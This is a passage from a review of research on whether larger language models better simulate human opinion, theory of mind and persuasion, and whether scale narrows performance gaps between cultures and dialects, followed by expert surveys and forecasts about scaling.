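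Among 23 models of known size, scores rose by 8.6 points with each tenfold increase in parameters (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4). In the Llama 2 family, however, the 7B version outscored both the 13B and the 70B. Scores also varied widely between model families. Google's Flan-T5-XXL, with about 11 billion parameters, scored 80.4%, close to the 80.6% of one GPT-4 version. The top model, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of the people, but 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median.

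These scores compare a model's yes or no with the majority's, so they still measure a kind of correctness. To measure fidelity, the researchers treated each model's probability of saying "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. They calculated how much agreement each statement attracted in that population and compared it with the figure for the human sample. The best correlation was 0.43. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60, and a perfect model could exceed that because it would not have the random error of a half-sized sample.

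The correlation rose with size among Falcon models, from 0.19 at 7 billion parameters to 0.37 at 40 billion and 0.43 at 180 billion, but it fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for the newer GPT-4o. Nguyen and colleagues think post-training probably made many models assign too much probability to one answer, so the populations they simulate are nearly unanimous. Newer closed models ranked highest on SimBench, which asked post-trained models to estimate percentages. GPT-4o may therefore be able to predict how people disagree better than its yes-or-no probabilities suggest.

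### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. The usual test is the false-belief task. For example, John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket while he is away. The question is where John will look for it.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 passages of this kind to 41 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In half the passages, the character saw the move and so had a true belief. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The best models, versions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. They beat models more than twice their size.

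Larger models also predicted people's answers better, including which passages people found confusing. Since people get about one passage in six wrong, a model that was always right would have better theory of mind than people but simulate them less faithfully. So far, models' accuracy and their ability to predict people's answers have improved together, but this may not continue as models approach perfect scores. Trott and colleagues tested no closed frontier models.

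Larger size seems to help only when a model has been trained on enough text. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, compared saved versions of OLMo 2 with Pythia models of similar size that were trained on about a tenth as much text. The Pythia models performed at chance whatever their size. The 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved late in training, but the smallest OLMo 2 model did not.

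Even the 13B model didn't succeed reliably. Before post-training, it recognized false beliefs more often than chance when a passage ended "John thinks the book is in the", but less often than chance when it ended "John looks for the book in the". People often use "thinks" for mistaken beliefs, so the model may have been responding partly to that word. As its scores on some false-belief passages rose, it also began to attribute false beliefs to characters who had seen the object being moved. Post-training improved its performance on the harder "looks for" version, which suggests that scaling up pretraining isn't the only way to make progress.

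It is also somewhat unclear what the task measures. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internal workings of a 14B Qwen2.5 model and found components that track any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, whether the representation is a belief or a photograph. A higher score may therefore reflect better tracking of changing facts rather than a special understanding of minds, although the researchers allow that both may contribute.

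More reasoning has not clearly helped with theory of mind. In *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well models identify and label the beliefs of characters in stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 93.0% of beliefs correctly without thinking and 92.9% with it. GPT-5 went from 92.0% to 92.5% when it reasoned for longer. These scores come from only 21 stories and are already high, so reasoning could still help on harder material. In strategic games, models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and the survey by van Duijn and colleagues concludes that neither size nor the usual ways of improving reasoning reliably helps.

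### Persuasion

Persuading people might require a model to understand how they think. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write short messages on ten US policy issues and tested them on 25,982 adults, some of whom were in comparison groups. The average message moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points, and a 7B Qwen model was about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

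The researchers described this as sharply diminishing returns, again meaning gain per added parameter. They suggested that larger models did better because they more often wrote coherent messages that stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer had a significant effect. Frontier models already did all of this perfectly, so the researchers expected little further gain from size, at least for short messages.

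*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much of the same team, tested conversations instead. Almost 77,000 people in the UK talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.6 points of persuasion, or 1.8 among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically. If developers divide extra compute evenly between parameters and training text, the 2024 result would imply about 1.5 points per tenfold increase. The two studies therefore broadly agree on the effect of scale, although they tested different kinds of persuasion in different countries.

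Post-training mattered more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the fitted trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both probably trained with far more compute. Among models post-trained by their developers, the researchers found no reliable effect of scale.

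The researchers also made a small open model, an 8B Llama, as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose what the Llama model said. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Prompting models to supply facts and evidence also made them more persuasive. But where post-training and prompting increased persuasion, they tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

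## Whether larger models close gaps between cultures

Larger models usually score higher on tests of cultural knowledge, but the average can rise even when some groups gain little. Ziems and colleagues found a hint of this in their survey results, where models' general ability hardly predicted how well they simulated people in Myanmar or Pakistan. Scale can also improve performance for every culture without narrowing the gaps between cultures, so the average and the gaps need to be measured separately.

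### Measuring a gap as models grow

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, proposed a formula for tracking gaps. They start from a power law for each group's error, E = αF^−β, where F is scale (usually training compute), α sets the starting level and β sets how fast the error falls. Dividing one group's error by another's gives the relative scaling law:

G(F) = E_treatment / E_baseline = γF^Δβ

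The baseline is a reference group, such as speakers of US English, and the treatment is the group compared with it. The initial disparity is γ = α_treatment / α_baseline, and Δβ = β_baseline − β_treatment is the difference between the two groups' rates of improvement. The gap narrows when Δβ is negative, because the treatment group improves faster, and widens when Δβ is positive, even if both groups improve.

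In an invented example, each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of a model's errors on questions about country A but only 10% of its errors on questions about country B.

| Relative compute | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 1.25 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 32.0% | 45.0% | 1.41 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 25.6% | 40.5% | 1.58 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 36.5% | 1.78 | 16.0 |
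| 10,000 | 16.4% | 32.8% | 2.00 | 16.4 |

The model improves on both countries at every step, but the ratio of its errors on B to its errors on A rises from 1.25 to 2. In this example, γ is 1.25 and Δβ is about 0.05.

The gap in points can also shrink while the ratio stays the same. If ten times the compute halved the errors on both countries, the ratio would stay at 1.25 while the gap fell from 10 points to 5. The relative scaling law would show no change, but people in country B would notice the smaller gap.

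### Subject areas and regional Englishes

To apply the formula, Held and colleagues trained 255 models with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, 85 on each of three collections of text: openly licensed material, filtered web pages, and web pages mixed with machine-written paraphrases.

On MMLU, the subject areas converged. With the mixed collection, as compute grew a hundredfold, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions, so the gap shrank from 0.71 to 0.05. With the openly licensed text, loss on humanities questions started 29% higher than on science and mathematics questions and ended within 5%. With filtered web pages, the gap fell only from 21% to 12%, which the researchers attribute to how little sound legal and philosophical writing such pages contain.

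Regional varieties of English did not converge in the same way. Held and colleagues measured how well their models predicted written texts from the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each country. Loss fell for every variety, but their gaps with US English changed at different rates.

| Variety | Gap with US English, per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrows by 0.3–0.5% |
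| Singapore | roughly unchanged |
| Nigeria | widens by 0.3–0.8% |
| Sri Lanka | widens by 0.5–0.9% |

These changes can reverse the order of two groups. With the openly licensed text, small models predicted Nigerian English better than Singaporean English, but the order flipped at about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A developer who tested only a small model would have wrongly expected larger models to predict Singaporean English worse than Nigerian English.

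The slopes correlated with the number of English speakers each region had online when linguists collected the texts. Across ten varieties, the correlation was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training text. A likely explanation is that regions with more people online supply more of the text that models learn from. However, with only ten varieties, a standard 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.96. The three collections of training text also aren't independent tests, because the regions were the same each time.

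The effects are also small. If the Nigerian trend continued from 10²⁰ FLOPs to the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model, the gap would widen by roughly another 2% to 4%. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, which might explain some of the difference in slopes. If Nigerian texts were inherently harder to predict, their total loss would fall by a smaller percentage even if models reduced the avoidable part equally fast. Researchers also don't know how much a slightly higher loss on Nigerian text matters to a Nigerian user.

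When Held and colleagues increased only model size, the gaps shifted much as they had before. When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more text of the same kind, every variety improved but the gaps stayed the same. This suggests that larger models use their extra capacity unevenly across varieties, although a model that small may be unable to learn rarer varieties however much text it is trained on.

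### Multiple choice and open answers

*CultureForest* (2026) tests whether models know how people in a country behave, which is different from predicting text from that country. Its 5,378 questions cover everyday conduct in 53 countries and regions. Each question combines three norms from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on customs. One such norm is that bargaining is acceptable in Afghan business meetings.

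The benchmark has three formats. In the easiest, the model picks the one option out of four that respects all three norms. In the middle format, it judges each option separately and gets credit only if all four judgments are right. In the hardest, it writes its own answer, and a small model trained partly on human judgments labels each norm as satisfied, violated or ignored. The penalty for ignoring a norm is half the penalty for violating it. The resulting scores run from −100 to 100, so they aren't percentages.

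| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Best frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 80.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Judging each option | 27.3% | 31.4% | 53.3% (GPT-5.2) |
| Open answer (−100 to 100) | 26.8 | 34.3 | 59.9 (o3) |

On multiple-choice questions, moving from 8B to 70B adds 15 points, but moving from 70B to the frontier adds almost nothing because the 70B model is already close to the ceiling. On open-answer questions, the same two steps add 8 and 26 points. Anyone who used only the multiple-choice format would conclude that scaling beyond 70B no longer helps.

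The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two Llama models come from different releases and the developers of the frontier models have not published their sizes. Mistral 7B scored 35.0 on open answers, slightly above the 70B Llama, so training and answer style also matter. Longer answers are more likely to mention a relevant norm, which may help the frontier models.

Even the weak models rarely recommended anything offensive. In its open answers, Llama 3.1 8B violated fewer than 1% of the norms but ignored 45% to 50% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored 26% to 29%. Low scores therefore mostly reflect advice too general to be useful in the country concerned.

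Reasoning before answering improved scores only modestly overall. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with reasoning in all three formats, falling from 48.0 to 45.5 on open answers.

### Whether the regional gaps shrink

*CultureForest* also compares each model's best region with its worst. It concludes that larger models raise the average without narrowing this gap, and that the gap widens in the middle format. The scores for individual models are more mixed.

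| Smaller and larger model | Multiple choice | Judging each option | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 29.9 → 11.3 | 44.3 → 39.8 | 91.2 → 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 72B | 20.3 → 15.0 | 44.7 → 34.6 | 91.0 → 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 27B | 19.3 → 20.5 | 17.3 → 50.6 | 100.9 → 78.2 |

The gap between cultures grew so much for Qwen3.5 in the middle format partly because the 0.8B model scored so low. It averaged only 7%, failing almost everywhere, so its scores could not differ much between cultures. The 27B model averaged 51%, which allowed much larger differences.

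Chance also inflates these gaps. If the questions are spread evenly, each region has about 100. A model with a true accuracy of 50% in all 53 regions would still show a gap of about 22 points between its best and worst regions by chance alone. At 96% accuracy, the gap would be about 9 points, close to the 11 points that Llama 3.3 70B shows on multiple choice.

The open-answer gaps are the most worrying because they barely change in the Llama and Qwen2.5 pairs. The smallest open-answer gap in the study, o3's, is still 72 points. The same regions also tend to be hard for different models, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.98 between their rankings. The models may share blind spots, but they all answered the same questions, and some countries' questions may simply be harder.

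Other tests show gaps opening as models grow. *ADAGE* (2026) measures culturally grounded reasoning by analogy in several languages. Gemma 3's score on Arabic rises from chance at 270 million parameters to 70.1% at 27B, but its score on Amharic reaches only 41.3%. Most models stay near chance on Amharic at every size. The smallest models score about the same in both languages because they can't do the task in either. Returns can also diminish within a language. Qwen3 gains 20.8 points on Arabic between 1.7B and 8B, but only 1.9 more by 32B.

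Older results were similarly uneven. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) tested models on everyday facts such as the usual color of a wedding dress. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, accuracy in English rose from 78% to 85% for China but fell from 51% to 44% for Iran and from 57% to 53% for Kenya. In a second test, models had to name the country that a statement described, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 9 points on Iran, 11 on Kenya and 10 on the United States. The first test had only 125 questions per country, so changes of a few points may be due to chance.

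### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model might do poorly on tasks about a culture because it never learned the facts, or because it learned them but doesn't use them. More parameters would help it store facts, but might help less if it already has them.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) looks for unused knowledge in 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters. It lists 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, and the figure who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Chinese and Mesopotamian.

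They then compared three measurements. The first used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts which tradition a figure belongs to from the model's internal activations as it processes the figure's name and role. In the second, the model chose the right figure from the ten who fill the same role. In the third, it had to produce the name unaided.

| Model | Probe | Choosing from ten | Naming unaided | Probe minus naming |
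|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1.2B | 79% | 20% | 9% | 70 points |
| Llama 3.2 3.2B | 83% | 60% | 18% | 65 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 74% | 25% | 63 points |
| Average of 18 models | 79% | 67% | 26% | 53 points |

The larger Llama models named far more figures, but the probe's accuracy also rose, so the gap between the two fell only from 70 points to 63. At that pace, closing the gap would take more than seven further tenfold increases in model size. The gap shrank in all five model families with more than one size, but it didn't close in any of them.

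Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural distinctions internally but lose them when producing an answer. Their experiment swapping activations between prompts about different cultures supports part of this conclusion. Swaps in the last quarter of a model's layers had the most influence on which name it preferred, so models seem to settle on a culture's name late.

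Still, the gap probably overstates how much usable knowledge the model fails to use, because the probe identifies a culture from a figure's name, while the naming task requires the model to recall the name itself. A person may recognize Perun as Slavic without being able to recall his name when asked for a Slavic sky god. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from spelling, which alone identified the right tradition 60% of the time.

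The choice among ten figures is better evidence, since all ten fill the same role and a model can't rule any out by topic. Models chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Their mistakes favored the dominant tradition. When they got a Roman figure wrong, they picked the Greek counterpart 49% of the time.

*CultureForest* tests more directly whether models use what they know. It counts a norm as known if a model accepts it and rejects its opposite. The smallest Qwen3.5 models, at 0.8B and 2B, did no better on questions whose norms they mostly knew, but models from 4B upward did clearly better on them. Scale therefore seems to help models apply cultural knowledge as well as acquire it. Writing the norms into the prompt improved every model's score, but the improvement stopped growing among the larger models, which still got many questions wrong.

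*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that models can often work out where a user comes from without adapting their answers. When prompts guided them to reason about the context, larger Qwen and Gemma models had a smaller gap between inferring the context and applying it, and Gemini 3.1 had almost no gap after a single clue.

### Choosing an answer and explaining it in Igbo

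A model may score better in one question format than another without having the knowledge being tested. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) uses 296 questions written with native speakers of Igbo, a language of southern Nigeria with roughly 30 million speakers. One question asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Models answered each question by multiple choice and in their own words, and a native-speaking linguist graded a sample of the free-form answers.

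On the same 59 questions, asked in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2% and 26.0%. None of the other six models explained more than 4.5% correctly.

Model size made little difference to the explanations. GPT-OSS 120B got 3.4% fully right, and its average knowledge score was about as low as those of Llama 3.3 70B and a 14B model trained on African languages. Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed when prompted in Igbo. Llama 3.3 70B did better, but its multiple-choice score still fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% when everything was in Igbo.

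Uzor and colleagues think the models lack the knowledge and do well on multiple choice by matching patterns. The wrong options in their questions make this plausible. For a proverb about sharing first with the extended family, one wrong option recommends strictly equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism", which a model could reject without any knowledge of the proverb. Most models' explanations were also about as inaccurate in English as in Igbo, so poor command of Igbo can't be the main cause of the errors.

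The mythology results are compatible with this reading. Training data probably includes a good deal about Roman and Chinese gods and far less about Igbo kola nut rituals, so errors about the gods may come mostly from failed recall and errors about the rituals mostly from missing knowledge. However, the Igbo percentages depend on one person's grading, and newer models may do much better than those tested, which are well behind the current frontier.

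### When communities want different answers

All these tests assume that each question has a right answer. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, a paper first released in 2023, challenge this assumption. They argue in four steps that a scaling law can't establish progress for everyone:

1. A performance score reflects the people whose data and judgments went into the test.
2. As test data grow, they come to include more distinct communities.
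3. Those communities may want incompatible things from a model, so no single score measures quality for all of them.
4. The larger the test data, the greater the risk that the score misrepresents some communities.

Here the groups disagree about the measure itself, whereas the usual complaint about bias is that a model scores lower for one group on an agreed measure. Diaz and Madaio give the example of fairness in India, where caste and religion matter in ways that tests designed around US discrimination law don't capture. People from different backgrounds also disagree about which remarks count as hate speech.

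A model's average rating can rise even as the model gets worse for one community. Suppose a larger model gives blunter feedback on people's writing. Of 100 raters, 90 come from a community that likes bluntness, and their average rating rises from 6 to 8. The other 10 come from a community that finds it rude, and their average falls from 6 to 3. The overall average still rises from 6 to 7.5, so a scaling curve would show an improvement.

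The argument is convincing about manners, morals and politics, but much weaker about facts. People may disagree about whether an answer on arranged marriage is respectful, but they have little reason to want different answers about the date of a festival. The argument also shows that a larger model could get worse for some people, but not that this usually happens. Most of the examples Diaz and Madaio cite of larger models doing worse come from work on models that are now several generations old.

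Reporting each community's results separately would solve part of the problem, and Diaz and Madaio suggest letting communities choose their own measures. This is difficult because communities overlap and change, and their members disagree. The cultural benchmarks mostly avoid such disagreement. Uzor and colleagues changed or removed questions that native speakers couldn't agree on, and *CultureForest* uses one set of norms per country. Rising scores on these tests are therefore evidence of progress on widely accepted customs, but provide little evidence of how models handle disputed ones.

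### Better data and local-language training

The main reply to pessimism about scale is that developers rarely increase size alone. They can also add text from neglected cultures, and a shortage of such text seems to explain some of the gaps. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) finds that models score highest in Western European languages and much lower in South Asian and African languages with little available text. The researchers attribute the uneven progress largely to the volume of data.

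*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026), which tests models on detecting offensive, racist or threatening language, provides the clearest case of targeted training narrowing a gap between cultures. Llama 3.3 70B did better than Llama 3.1 8B on the Arabic tasks but worse on the Bengali ones. Adapting the 70B model to each culture and task raised its Bengali average from 33.0 to 50.7 and its Arabic average from 65.1 to 67.6, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 17 without increasing the model's size.

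In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to identify nine national dialects of English in conversations and to choose replies in the right one. Accuracy rose substantially with model size and then leveled off, though the sizes assumed for the closed models are guesses. Even the best models were right only about 70% of the time and often mistook other dialects for American or British. Claude Opus 4.1 recognized Canadian English in 33% of cases and labeled it American in 31%. In Held's study, the gap between Canadian and US English narrowed slightly with scale, but getting better at predicting a dialect evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can distinguish it from a neighboring one.

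After training on dialogues that linguists helped design, an 8B Qwen3 model improved from about 30% to about 90% on the shortest conversations, ahead of the frontier models. Much of that gain reflects similarity between the training and test material, which the same process generated. The model also improved from 38.9% to 58.3% on real texts from six countries, which is better evidence that it learned something general.

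Training in more languages also tends to help the languages that are furthest behind. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) added languages to the post-training of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models for two tasks, mathematics and calling software tools. Low-resource languages gained most, while performance in high-resource languages leveled off. Size still mattered, because the smallest model, at 0.6B parameters, began to get worse at one of the tasks after four or five languages. Given these tasks, the result concerns language more than culture.

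A model with a better command of a language may be able to use knowledge it can't express in English. In 2024, Shen and colleagues found that models usually answered questions about a country better in English than in that country's language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other recent closed models answer most culture-specific questions better in the local language. This advantage tends to grow with model size and with training in the region. But in *MSQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions from many cultures, translating the questions into English raised accuracy from 21.1% to 25.5% in one comparison.

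Local data can also improve a model's language without improving its cultural knowledge. The 14B model trained on African languages scored 74.4% on multiple choice entirely in Igbo, compared with 46.1% for the 70B Llama, but Uzor and colleagues rated its explanations no better. Text in a language doesn't necessarily describe the customs of its speakers. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) reports steady gains from training an image-and-text model on explicitly cultural material, but the largest gains were in areas of culture that the data covered well.

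### Looking facts up

Retrieval is cheaper than retraining. A program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have memorized the facts. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture. Retrieving facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, removed 72% of the model's errors. A graph designed with the benchmark in mind removed 78%, and ordinary document retrieval removed slightly more.

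Searching the open web helps much less. In *MSQA*, it added 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite and nothing for DeepSeek-V3.2, which stayed at 18.5%. The paper found that searches often missed obscure facts in poorly indexed local sources, and that models sometimes failed to use what the search returned. Choosing sources more carefully can help. In *CORAL*, Lee, Song and Kang (2026) had a model check whether the retrieved passages suited the culture in question and search elsewhere if they didn't. In low-resource languages, this scored up to 3.58 points higher than the best alternatives.

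Chelombitko and colleagues expect retrieval and other changes at the answering stage to help more than further pretraining, because models in their study failed to produce a name far more often than they failed to represent the culture. They did not test retrieval, but they found that asking each question in both English and the local language recovered 36% more names than using the better language alone. A name counted as recovered if either set of answers got it right, so a user would still have to work out which answer to believe.

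Retrieval and extra training both depend on someone having written the facts down. Diaz and Madaio note that communities with low literacy, or that rely on radio, may be missing from web collections, and that some vulnerable groups may not want their data collected. Much Igbo knowledge is oral, so Uzor and colleagues worked with native speakers and linguists instead of scraping the web. Gathering training data this way would take far longer than adding another trillion tokens of English.

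## What researchers and forecasters have expected from more scale

Several groups have asked researchers how far they expect scale to take language models, and others have recorded predictions of test scores. These surveys and predictions show what people expected at the time, not what a larger model will do, though some can now be compared with results.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

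In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies and builds language models, for their views on 32 statements (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified.

Only 17% of respondents agreed that, with the compute and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. When asked how many of their colleagues would agree, respondents guessed 47% on average. This was the survey's largest gap between actual and predicted agreement.

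The claim is extreme, however, so anyone who could think of one important problem that scale wouldn't solve had a reason to disagree, even if they expected larger models to improve a great deal. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey didn't define but which usually means a system about as capable as people across most tasks. So roughly 40% or more must have seen large models as significant progress toward AGI while denying that scale would solve everything.

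Over 72% of respondents said the field focused too much on scaling up. About half thought that explicit linguistic structure, or strong assumptions designed by experts, would be necessary for some important problems. 61% expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw on specific findings from linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't draw on such findings.

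The sample may have understated support for scale, because 73% of respondents were academics. Few academics can afford to train the largest models, and 82% of those surveyed thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two thirds of them worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. According to the report, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

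The survey question asked about "current AI approaches", but press reports changed the wording. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as being about scaling up large language models. The original phrase is broader and could include reinforcement learning, or systems that combine a language model with other software. Someone who no longer expected much from larger models, but expected a lot from training them to reason, might answer the two versions differently.

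The 76% figure may also be based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, so its respondents hadn't seen most of what these models have done since.

Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. It is unclear how to measure this share, so later progress can't properly confirm or refute the estimate.

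More recent expert panels have mostly forecast the dates and consequences of advances in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. According to the review, answers to such questions vary substantially with the wording. It also cites a 2025 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. An expert can accept any of these dates without a view on whether larger models, better data or new methods will bring about the change.

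### Predictions of test scores against results

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on MATH and MMLU for each of the next four Junes. Steinhardt (2022) checked the predictions for the first June in *AI forecasting one year in*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025, including scores on FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems), OSWorld (simple computer tasks) and Cybench (problems from cybersecurity contests).

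| Test and date | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% | about +11 points |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +20 points |

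The 2021 forecasts were far too low. Both results fell in the extreme tails of the forecasters' ranges, although Hypermind's software limited how wide those ranges could be. Forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly optimistic at the time, but a model did so in 2022. Samotsvety, another forecasting group with a good track record and no such software limits, had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

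Minerva, a Google model with extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, set the MATH record. The forecasters had seen a best score of 6.9% and did not foresee the effect of such targeted training. Cobbe and colleagues' extrapolation for GSM8K failed for a similar reason.

A year later, Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, estimated where the next gains had come from. The MATH record had risen by 18 points to 69.6%, set by a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics. Steinhardt guessed that about 6 of those points came from a larger and better model, about 2 from more pretraining data, and about 8 from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. On MMLU, GPT-4 set the record without special training, and most of the gain came from scaling up. Hypermind's forecasters again gave a range for MMLU that was much too low.

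Human forecasters have underestimated new methods on some tests and scale on others. This matches the evidence from model families, in which pretraining and size contributed most to gains in stored knowledge, while training to reason contributed most to gains in mathematics. But Steinhardt's breakdown is only an informed guess.

By 2025 the errors were smaller and no longer all in the same direction. Epoch AI attributes the large error on Cybench to some forecasters ignoring the existing trend and others thinking developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The 421 forecasters were not typical researchers, as half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Yet even they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue of only $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

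Forecasts of mathematical research have also proved cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI solved one in 2026. One event can't prove a 30% forecast wrong, but a result this early suggests that the lower quarter underestimated the pace of progress.

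### CSET's projection for larger budgets

In *Scaling AI*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2023) projected that larger training budgets would improve accuracy only slightly. Lohn started from OpenAI's scaling curve for how often its models write a working program, and converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train.

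| Training budget | Programs that work | Programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 36% |
| $100 million | 74% | 26% |
| $1 billion | about 80% | about 20% |
| $1 trillion | 91% | 9% |

A 10,000-fold increase in cost, from $100 million to $1 trillion, removes about two thirds of the failures. Whether that is a small gain depends on how much a working program is worth. Lohn acknowledged that small improvements might unlock valuable or risky abilities.

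The projection was already too low as a forecast of what AI would achieve when it came out. A system that used GPT-4 more cleverly had set a record of 94.4% on the same problems, which Lohn pointed out and took as a sign that ingenuity can outperform investment. The projection remains untested as an estimate of what scale alone would add, because no developer has spent ten thousand times as much on the methods of 2023.

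Lohn also saw early signs that diminishing returns were reducing the appetite for larger models. The time between GPT models had roughly doubled with each generation, from 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and OpenAI claimed not to be training GPT-5. Spending has since risen sharply, contrary to this expectation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Part of this money pays for running models for users, so the spending figures don't show how large training runs have become.

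### Current positions

Most people on all sides agree that scale has helped but disagree about what to do next. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made the case for continued scaling in a 2024 report. It expected that larger models, more data and more compute alone could produce much more powerful systems within a decade. It estimated that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, developers might train models with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. Better algorithms might contribute another factor of about 1,000, making the effective increase about a millionfold.

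Goel, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Position: Enough of Scaling LLMs! Lets Focus on Downscaling*, argue for smaller models with carefully chosen training data and adaptation to particular fields. Much of their case is about the resources that scaling uses. They calculate that a 10% improvement in performance takes about 3.3 times the carbon emissions. This assumes that performance rises as a fixed power of model size. Benchmark accuracy generally doesn't, so the number is only illustrative.

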